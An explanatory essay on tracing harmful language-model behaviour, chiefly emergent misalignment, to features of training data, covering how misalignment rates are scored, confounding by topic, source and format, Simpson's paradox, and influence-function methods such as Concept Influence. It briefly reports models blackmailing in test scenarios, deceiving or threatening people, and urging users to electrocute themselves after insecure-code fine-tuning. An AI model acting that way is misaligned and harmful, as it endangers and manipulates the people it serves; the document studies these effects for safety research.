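# Tracing harmful model behaviour to features of the training data when topic or source confounds the evidence

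## What is claimed when a harmful behaviour is blamed on a feature of the training data?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next piece of text well. Some of the resulting models behave harmfully, for example by giving dangerous advice, deceiving people, or threatening them in test scenarios. Because the weights come from the data, researchers look for the cause there, which is called training data attribution. They often blame a property of the documents, such as too much sarcasm or bad advice. For example, Anthropic attributed blackmail attempts by its model Claude to stories about evil AI.

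Blaming a harmful behaviour on a feature of the training data means claiming that the feature caused it. Such claims are hard to test in text because documents that differ in one feature often differ in others. For example, sarcastic documents differ from sincere ones in subject, layout and source website, and any of these differences could have caused a behaviour that is blamed on sarcasm.

### How a model is trained

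Developers train a model in stages, and a suspected property can enter at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers, unlike most, published the data for every stage. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with web pages as the largest source. Mid-training uses a much smaller selection of 100 billion tokens, meant to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally unsuited to practical use until further training adapts it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers to prompts. Preference training then shows it pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts it towards the better one. Olmo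 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers earn rewards.

Training stages can overlap in the kinds of data they use. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction examples and worked reasoning in their mid-training mix, so clean fine-tuning data would not by itself show that web pages caused the harmful behaviour.

Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. Few researchers can afford to repeat that to test a hypothesis, so most experiments use fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples are enough to change a model's behaviour.

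### Emergent misalignment, and how researchers count it

Many of those experiments concern emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o solely on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes told users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists later work that produced the effect with wrong advice on many subjects, and even with data whose individual examples look harmless. Researchers still dispute why training on narrow data has such broad effects. Models also vary greatly in susceptibility. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible).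 Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may be due to the tuning method, which altered the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers, so it is weak evidence that newer models are immune.

Counting the behaviour takes some machinery. Researchers put a set of questions to the model, collect several answers to each, and have a second language model, the judge, grade every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how safe and ethical it is) and again for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs: an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count. Domingues and colleagues draw ten answers per free-form prompt and compute, in essence,

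*misaligned rate = coherent answers scoring below 30 ÷ all coherent answers*

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how the answers are scored. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored identical answers with different judges and different treatment of scores exactly on the threshold, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual content. 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological themes. A rate of 5% after training on suspect data therefore proves little without a comparison model. Domingues and colleagues built comparison models for twelve of their thirteen datasets by training on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, and the misalignment rates of these models barely changed.

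A single rate can also miss the harm. The insecure-code models scored 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, although discriminatory answers had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase.

### Feature, topic, source, task, format

Suppose a model has begun to belittle people who ask it for help, and someone suspects that sarcasm in its training data is the cause. Sarcasm is then the *feature*, a property of training documents that might have caused the behaviour. The *topic* of many of the sarcastic documents is politics, and the *source* of most of them is one discussion forum. Their *format* is a post with replies, while other documents may be code or a question with an answer. These four terms describe training documents, whereas *task* describes what a prompt asks the model to do, such as advise, criticise or summarise. The model may belittle people when asked to criticise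 their work but not when asked to summarise it.

People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes cancer. Taking away the lighters would not prevent the cancer. Smoking here is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them. The forum could be a confounder in the sarcasm case. Its members are sarcastic, but they may also be openly contemptuous of beginners, and that contempt could have taught the model to belittle people even if the sarcasm had no effect.

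*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a 200-billion-token sample of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that the two labels were nearly independent overall. Their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means the labels are independent and 1 means one determines the other. Some pairs still tend to occur together, such as documentation and software development. The low average is only mildly reassuring, because neither label records whether a page is sarcastic, and sarcasm could be concentrated in a few parts of the web even if topic and format were almost unrelated.

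### The comparison behind the claim

Put precisely, blaming a feature means comparing two sets of training data. Call the actual data D, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D only in the feature. The same procedure trains models on each, and

*effect of the feature = E[ r(A(D)) ] − E[ r(A(D′)) ]*

where A is the training procedure, r the rate of harmful behaviour in the trained model, and E an average over training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the same chain of choosing data, training and measuring to define the general problem of predicting how a model would have behaved on other data.

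The formula takes an average because training involves chance, both in the starting weights and in the order of the examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that identical data can yield different models, so a difference between one original and one retrained model may have nothing to do with the data. Averaging also means that the formula describes a way of training and doesn't establish what happened in any particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the particular model as a separate problem, which they make answerable by fixing the starting weights and the order of examples. A company whose released model has misbehaved may well care more about explaining that particular model.

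In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edit pretraining documents and retrain on them. They point out that a feature can have a causal effect without being the only cause, so the behaviour need not vanish when the feature is removed. If removing sarcasm reduced belittling answers from 12% to 9%, sarcasm would have an effect of three percentage points in that mixture of data, and something else would account for the remaining 9%.

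It is hard to make a D′ that differs only in sarcasm. The quickest way is to delete every sarcastic document, but this also removes political argument and forum chatter, and it shrinks the dataset. Deleting the same number of random documents from a comparison copy corrects only for the change in size. Rewriting each sarcastic document in a sincere voice keeps the topic and the size, but it is unclear what the sincere version of a sarcastic joke would be. It would probably be longer and more polite, and would state an opinion that the original only implied.

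Language models make this kind of edit easy, but they can also change things other than the intended feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score answers during preference training, and used GPT-4o to change single attributes of a text, such as its sentiment. The rewrites nearly always corrected typos as well. If negative reviews contain more typos, comparing originals with rewrites mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of spelling. *RATE* therefore rewrites each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compares the two rewritten versions, so that both contain the rewriter's incidental changes. This works if those changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The same method should work for training data, by comparing D′ with a copy of D whose sarcasm has been removed and then restored by rewriting.

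*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes two effects that an attribute of a text can have on human readers. Attributes of language are often correlated; texts with factual errors, for instance, may also be inflammatory. The *natural* effect of an attribute includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The *isolated* effect is that of the attribute alone, with the surrounding language distributed identically in texts with and without it. The two effects could differ widely, but people who make claims about training data seldom specify which they mean. A developer who plans to drop the sarcastic documents wholesale needs something close to the natural effect, while one who plans to keep them and edit out the sarcasm needs the isolated effect.

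### A document has no behaviour

In a drug trial, the unit of analysis is the patient, and researchers can record whether each patient took the drug and whether they recovered. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* that language models have no equally obvious unit. Sarcasm is a feature of individual documents, but belittling users is a behaviour of the trained model, which learned from all of its documents together. Researchers therefore can't build a table with one row per document, a column for the feature and a column for the behaviour. They use one of three substitutes instead.

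An attribution score estimates how much a single document contributed to the behaviour. Many scores come from influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the effect of adding or removing a document. Scores allow comparisons across very many documents, but they are only estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the approximation with its target, because influence calculations can track something other than the result of retraining without the document. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) adds that scoring documents against a single test answer favours those with similar wording. A million scores can give a very precise average for sarcastic documents even if the scores themselves are wrong.

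Measuring behaviour on each test prompt has the advantage of capturing what the model actually does. Elazar and colleagues could use this measure because their features differ between prompts. They test whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often alongside his name in the training data, and that place varies from person to person. Sarcasm in the training data does not vary between prompts. Every prompt goes to the same model, trained on the same sarcastic documents, so adding prompts does not add a model trained without those documents. Prompts do show where a behaviour appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence either, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) averages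 them before any statistical test.

Behaviour per trained model is the only one of these measures that matches the definition, but it is expensive. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained twelve times for each filtered dataset, using four sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Domingues and colleagues trained only once for each of 104 pairings of model and dataset, so their error bars cover the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs. At the scale of Olmo 3, each additional data point would cost millions of dollars. Retraining also can't correct a badly built D′. If removing the sarcastic documents also removed the forum they came from, twelve runs will measure the combined effect accurately but won't separate the effect of the sarcasm from that of the forum.

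### Explaining, predicting, removing

Researchers may want to explain a harmful behaviour, predict it or remove it, and papers often shift between these aims. Explanation requires comparing D with D′. Prediction requires only a dependable association, as when carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer without causing it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The fine-tuning data cannot have affected those activations, because the model had not yet seen it. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts a model's output from the list of training examples included, which can succeed even if nobody identifies a feature that the important examples share.

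Removal is judged by whether the behaviour declines when the data change. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Retraining without the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Removing the *least* influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores evidently identified examples that affect the misalignment, but most of it remained after the top fifth was removed, and one cannot tell from the ranking alone what the influential examples have in common.

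The harmfulness of the training examples is not enough to explain the misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard, a safety classifier, distinguished the two almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did. Yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Removing data can also stop a behaviour without explaining it. A developer could drop the whole forum, see the belittling answers disappear, and still not know whether sarcasm contributed to them.

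## How can topic or source make the wrong feature look responsible?

Sarcasm can look responsible for a harmful behaviour simply because sarcastic documents tend to be about politics. If an attribution method gives political documents high scores, for whatever reason, sarcastic documents will also score high on average.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a model that belittles its users was trained on 10,000 documents about politics and 90,000 about cooking. Sarcasm appears in 60% of the politics documents and 5% of the cooking documents. To find the cause, researchers run an attribution method and flag the documents with the highest scores. They flag 20% of the politics documents and 2% of the cooking documents, and within each topic the rate is the same for sarcastic and non-sarcastic documents.

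The method flags 20% of the 6,000 sarcastic politics documents (1,200) and 2% of the 4,500 sarcastic cooking documents (90). In total, it flags 1,290 of the 10,500 sarcastic documents, or 12.3%. The same calculation gives 2.8% for the remaining documents.

| | Politics | Cooking | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, flagged / total | 1,200 / 6,000 = 20% | 90 / 4,500 = 2% | 1,290 / 10,500 = 12.3% |
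| Not sarcastic, flagged / total | 800 / 4,000 = 20% | 1,710 / 85,500 = 2% | 2,510 / 89,500 = 2.8% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |

Sarcastic documents are 4.4 times as likely to have a flag, although sarcasm makes no difference within either topic. Each overall rate is an average of 20% and 2%, weighted by the mix of topics. Politics accounts for 57% of the sarcastic documents but only 4.5% of the others:

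*sarcastic: 0.571 × 20% + 0.429 × 2% = 12.3%*

*not sarcastic: 0.045 × 20% + 0.955 × 2% = 2.8%*

A larger corpus with the same proportions would not remove the confounding. With ten times as many documents, the ratio would still be 4.4, and a significance test would only make the researchers more confident in it.

Associations between features and influence scores in real data can be poor guides to the cause. When Paulo and colleagues rated their bad-advice examples against a rubric, influence scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was. But selecting training data by the rubric ratings changed misalignment less effectively than selecting it by influence. Wrongness and assertiveness may have accompanied whatever made the examples influential, or the ratings may have been too crude.

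### The causal graph

A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables affect which others. In the graph for the invented example, one arrow runs from topic to sarcasm, because people are more often sarcastic about politics than about cooking. The other runs from topic to flagging, because the method flags political documents more often. No arrow joins sarcasm to flagging, but the two are still associated because topic affects both. Statisticians call the route from sarcasm back to topic and then forward to flagging a back-door path.

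The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains causation in terms of an ideal intervention, which sets a variable without regard to its usual causes. Suppose an editor tossed a coin for each document to decide whether to rewrite it as sarcastic or sincere. Topic would then no longer affect sarcasm. If the flagging rates for the two topics stayed the same, the method would flag about 3.8% of the sarcastic documents and the same share of the sincere ones. Comparing documents within a topic also blocks the back-door path through topic, and the adjustment formula combines those comparisons into one overall effect.

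Researchers need to know something about how documents are produced before they can draw the graph. Suppose sarcasm makes a document more hostile, and hostile documents get more flags. Hostility is then a *mediator*, a step through which sarcasm has its effect, and comparing only equally hostile documents would hide a real effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a confounder and a mediator can produce exactly the same data, so statistics alone cannot show whether to hold a variable fixed.

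Topic is fairly safe to treat as a confounder, since writers usually choose a subject before a tone. Format is less safe, because Wettig and colleagues define it by a page's style, intent and venue, and sarcasm is arguably part of style. Comparing only pages with the same format could therefore remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### When topic hides a real effect

The opposite error occurs when a harmful feature is concentrated in a topic with low scores. In a second version of the example, with the same 10,000 politics and 90,000 cooking documents, 1% of the politics documents and 30% of the cooking documents are sarcastic. Sarcasm doubles the flagging rate in both topics, from 20% to 40% in politics and from 2% to 4% in cooking.

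| | Politics | Cooking | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, flagged / total | 40 / 100 = 40% | 1,080 / 27,000 = 4% | 1,120 / 27,100 = 4.1% |
| Not sarcastic, flagged / total | 1,980 / 9,900 = 20% | 1,260 / 63,000 = 2% | 3,240 / 72,900 = 4.4% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2 | 2 | 0.93 |

Overall, sarcastic documents are now flagged slightly less often than the rest. A developer who looked only at the totals would conclude that sarcasm was harmless and leave it in the training data.

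Both examples are cases of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears, emerges or reverses within its subgroups. The link between cigarette lighters and lung cancer would disappear among people who smoke equally heavily. The encyclopedia illustrates a hidden effect with an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. If smokers exercised much more than non-smokers, they might have less heart disease overall, even though smoking raised the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't.

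Neither error could arise if sarcasm were equally common in every topic, or if topic had no bearing on flagging. Complete reversals also seem to be rare. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which a randomly generated table had at most a 3% chance of showing one. But corpora are not random tables, and confounding can make an effect look several times too large or too small without reversing it. A reversal does not prove confounding either, since *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao) argues that some cases of the paradox have other explanations.

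### When the feature has only one source

Comparing documents within groups corrected the result in both examples because each topic contained both sarcastic and sincere documents. Now suppose 10,000 documents come from a forum where every post is sarcastic, and 90,000 come from recipe sites with no sarcasm. The method flags 20% of the forum posts and 2% of the recipes.

A sincere forum post would have a 2% chance of a flag if sarcasm matters and the forum does not, and a 20% chance if the reverse is true. The predictions of these two explanations differ only for sincere forum posts and sarcastic recipes, and the corpus contains neither. They therefore fit the data equally well, and collecting more documents from the same sites would not show which is right. The data lack overlap, the condition that every group contains documents both with and without the feature.

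If the forum has a few sincere posts, researchers could compare them with the sarcastic ones, although the result might not hold for other sites. If it has none, researchers have to write some or find sarcasm elsewhere.

Real datasets come close to this extreme. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. One author wrote 99% of the racist tweets. A classifier could do well on this collection by learning that author's style and favourite subjects, so we could not tell from its test score whether it had learned anything about racism.

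### How the corpus came together

People who assemble a corpus seldom choose documents for one feature at a time. They add whole sources, each with its own mix of features. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) measured these mixes in the Pile, a public training corpus that combines 22 sources. Toxic documents scored higher for quality than the others because books contain more profanity and sex than the rest of the Pile but are also better edited. If toxic documents in the Pile turned out to improve a model's writing, the cause might be the editing rather than the toxicity.

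Length is another possible confounder. Highly toxic documents were 3.5 times as long as the average document in the Pile, and 2.5 times as long in C4, a corpus of web pages. C4 has no separate collection of books, so books cannot fully explain the difference there. Controlling only for source would therefore not fully control for length.

Experimenters can create the same difficulty themselves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), all the toxic data added to pretraining came from the forum 4chan, so toxicity and source varied together. Fine-tuning datasets often differ in format as well as content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching the data between advice-seeking and coding formats, with the content unchanged, considerably lowered misalignment. If models trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice behave differently, the difference may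 therefore be due as much to format as to the kind of harm.

### Filters that select on topic

Developers filter web pages before training, usually to remove offensive text or to keep high-quality pages. A filter that favours certain topics also changes the mix of topics, so any change in the model may come from the new mix.

Wettig and colleagues measured this for FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter that rates the educational value of web pages. They trained one model on the highest-rated pages and another on pages picked at random within each combination of topic and format, in the same proportions as the filter's selection. Average accuracy on nine tests was 51.6% without the filter, 54.2% with it and 53.8% with the matched mix. Matching the mix alone thus produced 84% of the gain, which one might otherwise have credited to the educational value of the individual pages. For another filter, DCLM-fasttext,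 the figure was only 35%, so the amount of confounding by topic and format can vary widely between filters.

Controlling for only topic or only format would have been misleading. Copying only FineWeb-Edu's topics reproduced 29% of the gain, and copying only its formats reproduced 33%. Either result alone would have suggested that most of the gain came from the choice of individual pages. These percentages are imprecise because the whole gain was only 2.6 points. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning rather than harmful behaviour, but a filter could change harmful behaviour in the same way, by changing the mix of topics.

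Filters for offensive text also remove other text. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into clusters and found that only 31% were in mostly sexual clusters. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they come from a model built on tweets. Even so, if a model trained on the filtered pages behaved better, the removal of obscenity would be only one possible reason.

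A filter can create an association that did not exist on the web. Suppose a quality filter lowers a page's score for sarcasm and raises it for political content. Sarcastic recipes then fall below the threshold while sarcastic political essays stay above it. In the pages that remain, sarcasm is associated with politics even if the two were unrelated before. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent in their corpus before quality filtering, but this may not hold for the data a model is trained on.

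### Classifiers that detect topic or dialect

Nobody can read billions of documents to decide which are toxic, so researchers use a classifier. If the classifier partly detects topic, a study of the documents it labels toxic will partly measure the effects of their topic.

Wiegand and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in which abuse was confounded with football. The collection's creators had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse and found many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly linked to abuse in the collection included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and applied it to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but by manual inspection at most 5% were, so at most one in fourteen of the tweets it labelled abusive could have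 been abusive. Attribution scores for documents labelled "abusive" would largely measure the influence of sport.

A classifier can also learn to associate a topic with harmlessness. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied comments by Wikipedia editors and found that topics such as article editing and citations made up 58% of the normal comments but 18% of the toxic ones, so talk about editing can become a sign of civility. Removing all comments on these topics, more than half the dataset, did not reduce accuracy on Wikipedia and improved it on Twitter. The problem may extend to current corpora, since the classifier used to filter Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens, was trained on a closely related set of Wikipedia comments.

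Dialect causes similar errors. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), toxicity classifiers are more likely to label tweets in African American English as toxic. Vocabulary and subject account for part of this bias. When *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the bias in most cases shrank but did not disappear. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that most topics had no association with dialect, while a few were both strongly associated with it and often labelled abusive. The confounding may therefore be severe in a few topics and absent from the rest.

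*Dolma* (2024) provides the best counterevidence. It applied its toxicity classifier to comments from Reddit forums for different countries, and the share labelled toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two places. This suggests that the classifier treats national varieties of English similarly, but it does not test dialects within a country. Five points could also be a large relative difference if the classifier labels few comments toxic.

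Classifiers also differ in what they label harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied several to web sentences that mention named people. Of the sentences that the Dolma classifier labelled harmful, Profanity Check, a tool used to filter the Pile, labelled only 35.8% harmful. Two researchers asking whether toxic text causes some behaviour could be studying largely different text if they used different classifiers. The Dolma classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Across the harm filters, pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among these women, which suggests that the filters were partly responding to the topic of pornography.

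A final source of error is mistaking text *about* harm for harmful text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) notes that a medical article on preventing suicide may get a toxic label because it contains the word "self-harm". It estimates that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in web corpora are toxic, while 3.4% to 10.6% discuss a harmful topic in a legitimate way. A classifier that grouped the two together could easily produce a "harmful" set made up mostly of news, health advice or scholarship.

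### Test prompts that share a topic with the suspected documents

The choice of test prompts can cause confounding even when the corpus is well balanced and the classifier is perfect. Influence scores depend on the prompts, so if the prompts are about politics, political documents may score high because of their subject.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what such scores detect by training small models on Wikipedia and tracing facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, back to training sentences. On average, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, probably because the scoring method gives extra weight to a name in a very short sentence.

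These scores may be right, since sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France, and they may make a model more likely to answer "Paris". But assuming that a high-scoring sentence states the fact would be wrong at least four times in five.

The choice of test prompts could reverse the result in the original sarcasm example. Suppose the 20% flagging rate for politics arose because the researchers tested the model with political questions. If they used cooking questions instead, the rates might swap, to 2% for politics and 20% for cooking. The method would then flag 120 sarcastic politics documents and 900 sarcastic cooking documents, or 9.7% of all sarcastic documents, against 19.2% of sincere ones. Sarcastic documents would go from being flagged about four times as often as sincere ones to about half as often, even though the model and the documents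 were the same.

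## Do attribution scores pick out the cause or the subject matter?

In the invented example, switching from political to cooking questions reversed the result for sarcasm. This can happen because an influence score is calculated partly from the test question, so it tends to be higher for documents on the same subject. Researchers have tried measuring a trait inside the model instead of a particular answer and removing the patterns that most documents share. Both changes can make the scores more useful for choosing data, but neither reliably separates what a document is about from what the model learned from it.

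### How an influence function scores a document

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training document were given slightly more weight. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s, and researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017 and to large language models in 2023. Kowal and colleagues give the full derivation.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the training documents badly. The gradient of the loss on a document z, written ∇L(z), lists for each weight how much that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction, −∇L(z), to improve the model's prediction of z.

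The other documents push back. At the end of training all the pushes balance, and giving z extra weight shifts the balance only until the others resist equally hard. How soon they do so depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A push of 1 moves a weight by 1 where the curvature is 1, but by only 0.1 where the curvature is 10. A matrix H, called the Hessian, records the curvature for every pair of weights, and its inverse turns the push into a movement:

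*change in weights = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

It remains to work out what this movement does to the model's behaviour. Let m be any smooth measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model gives a certain belittling answer. Its gradient ∇m records how m responds to each weight, so

*influence of z on m = −∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

The influence is the rate at which m changes per unit of extra weight on z. Deleting z from a set of n documents removes a weight of 1/n, so it should change m by about −1/n times the influence.

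The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not true of language models. The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have seven billion rows, so researchers approximate it. Kowal and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples, and included only the model's attention layers. These approximations add errors, but scores would favour documents on the same subject even if the Hessian were exact.

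### Why one test answer favours its own subject

The gradient of an answer's log-probability depends on the particular words in the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) derives this gradient at a model's last layer. The gradient points towards the internal vector for the word that occurred and away from the average vector of the words the model expected. A training document that uses the same words in similar contexts will push the model in a similar direction, whatever its tone.

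Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test answer is a belittling reply to a question about tax returns. Its gradient has a part of size 3 for tax vocabulary and a part of size 1 for contempt. A polite tax guide pushes the model by 3 towards tax vocabulary and not at all towards contempt. A contemptuous post about football pushes it by 2 towards contempt and not at all towards tax. If we ignore curvature, the influence is the sum of the products of matching parts:

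*polite tax guide: 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9*

*contemptuous football post: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2*

The calculation is correct, because the guide makes that particular answer more likely by making the words in it more likely. But the researchers wanted to know why the model belittles people, and the guide has nothing to do with that.

Averaging over many test answers can help if their subjects differ. With ten belittling answers on ten subjects, the tax part of the average gradient shrinks to 0.3 while the contempt part stays at 1. The guide then scores 0.9 and the football post still scores 2. If all ten answers were about tax, the guide would still score 9. Kowal and colleagues found that averaging over five test answers instead of one made little difference, although five may have been too few.

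Earlier research had found that influence scores favour shared words. According to Kowal and colleagues, Han and colleagues reported in 2020 that the most influential examples often shared wording with the test input, and Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that simple keyword search could rival influence methods at tracing facts to training documents.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, repeated the comparison on the 2022 test with newer models. For Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search placed 87% of the documents supporting a fact in its top 50, and the best gradient method placed 26%. They then built a harder test by training models on consistent falsehoods, such as replacing Italy with Canada, so that shared words were a poorer guide to the relevant documents. On this test, keyword search found 31% of the relevant documents and the best gradient method found 63%. The two tests use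 different facts, which may account for some of the change, but the ranking of the methods evidently depends on how much wording the relevant documents share with the question.

Finding the document that states a fact is also different from finding the document that made the model state it. On the older test, a gradient method called LESS placed only 3.6% of the supporting documents in its top 50. Yet Llama-3.1-8B stated 29% of the facts when retrained without the ten documents that LESS ranked highest, compared with 39% when retrained without the ten that keyword search ranked highest. Jiao and colleagues did not compare these figures with random removal, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Still, LESS was better than keyword search at finding documents that affected the model, despite being much worse at finding the right subject matter.

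### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, keeps the influence function but changes what it measures. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that tracks a trait such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). If v is that direction and a the activations on a test text, then v · a measures how strongly the trait is present. Using this as m gives

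*Concept Influence of z = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

The test text still affects the score, because the activations come from it. But a document no longer scores higher simply for making the exact words of the answer more likely.

A few simplifications turn this formula into a score that takes much less compute. Ignoring curvature removes H. Kowal and colleagues then ignore how the weights connect the test text to the training document, which leaves only the match between v and the push that z gives to its own activations. This push points roughly from the activations on the answer the model would have written towards the activations on the answer in the training data. The result is Projection Difference, a score other researchers had already proposed. Dropping the model's own answer leaves Vector Filter, an ordinary probe score.

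| Method | What it calculates for a training document | Seconds per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | estimated effect on a test answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | estimated effect on the trait direction | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) | 142 |
| Vector Filter | v · activations on the training answer | 57 |

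The times for the first two methods exclude the calculation of H, so the real gap is wider.

Kowal and colleagues describe the scores that need less compute as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but these approximations leave out a great deal. Vector Filter measures how strongly the trait appears in the original model's activations when the model processes a document. It uses no information about training, so a document can score highly because it shows the trait strongly, even if it didn't teach the trait. If the model already writes evil answers to some question, one more evil answer in the training data may change very little. Projection Difference partly corrects for this by subtracting the same measurement for the model's own answer.

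### Filtering data with these scores

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmful or wrong, and the other half was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

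Concept Influence's lead was less consistent elsewhere. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and medical datasets, though Concept Influence still beat ordinary influence functions throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions also did worse than the methods that use a trait direction. Training on insecure code did not misalign that model, so there was no misalignment to attribute to that data.

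In the most striking result, training Qwen on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, whereas training on a small subset with high influence scores gave about 10. But half of the full dataset was harmless, and any method that removed that half would probably raise the score. The increase therefore does not show how well the method chose among harmful examples. A random sample of the insecure examples would be a better comparison.

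The harmful and harmless examples in each dataset share a subject. Both halves of the medical dataset, for example, are about medicine. A method that detected only the broad subject could not have distinguished the harmful examples from the harmless ones, so the successful scores must contain other information. But we cannot tell from a dataset on one subject whether the method would ignore subject in a mixed corpus, where most of the sarcasm might be in documents about politics.

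The scores that need little compute, Vector Filter and Projection Difference, worked poorly when the training data did not resemble the trait. In one example from the dataset of mathematical mistakes, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the wrong solution gives a total of 144 clips instead of 72. Nothing in the example looks evil. On this dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the scores needing little compute suit cases where the training data and the test questions are similar. Emergent misalignment is interesting largely because the two differ, so an investigator would often need the methods that take more compute.

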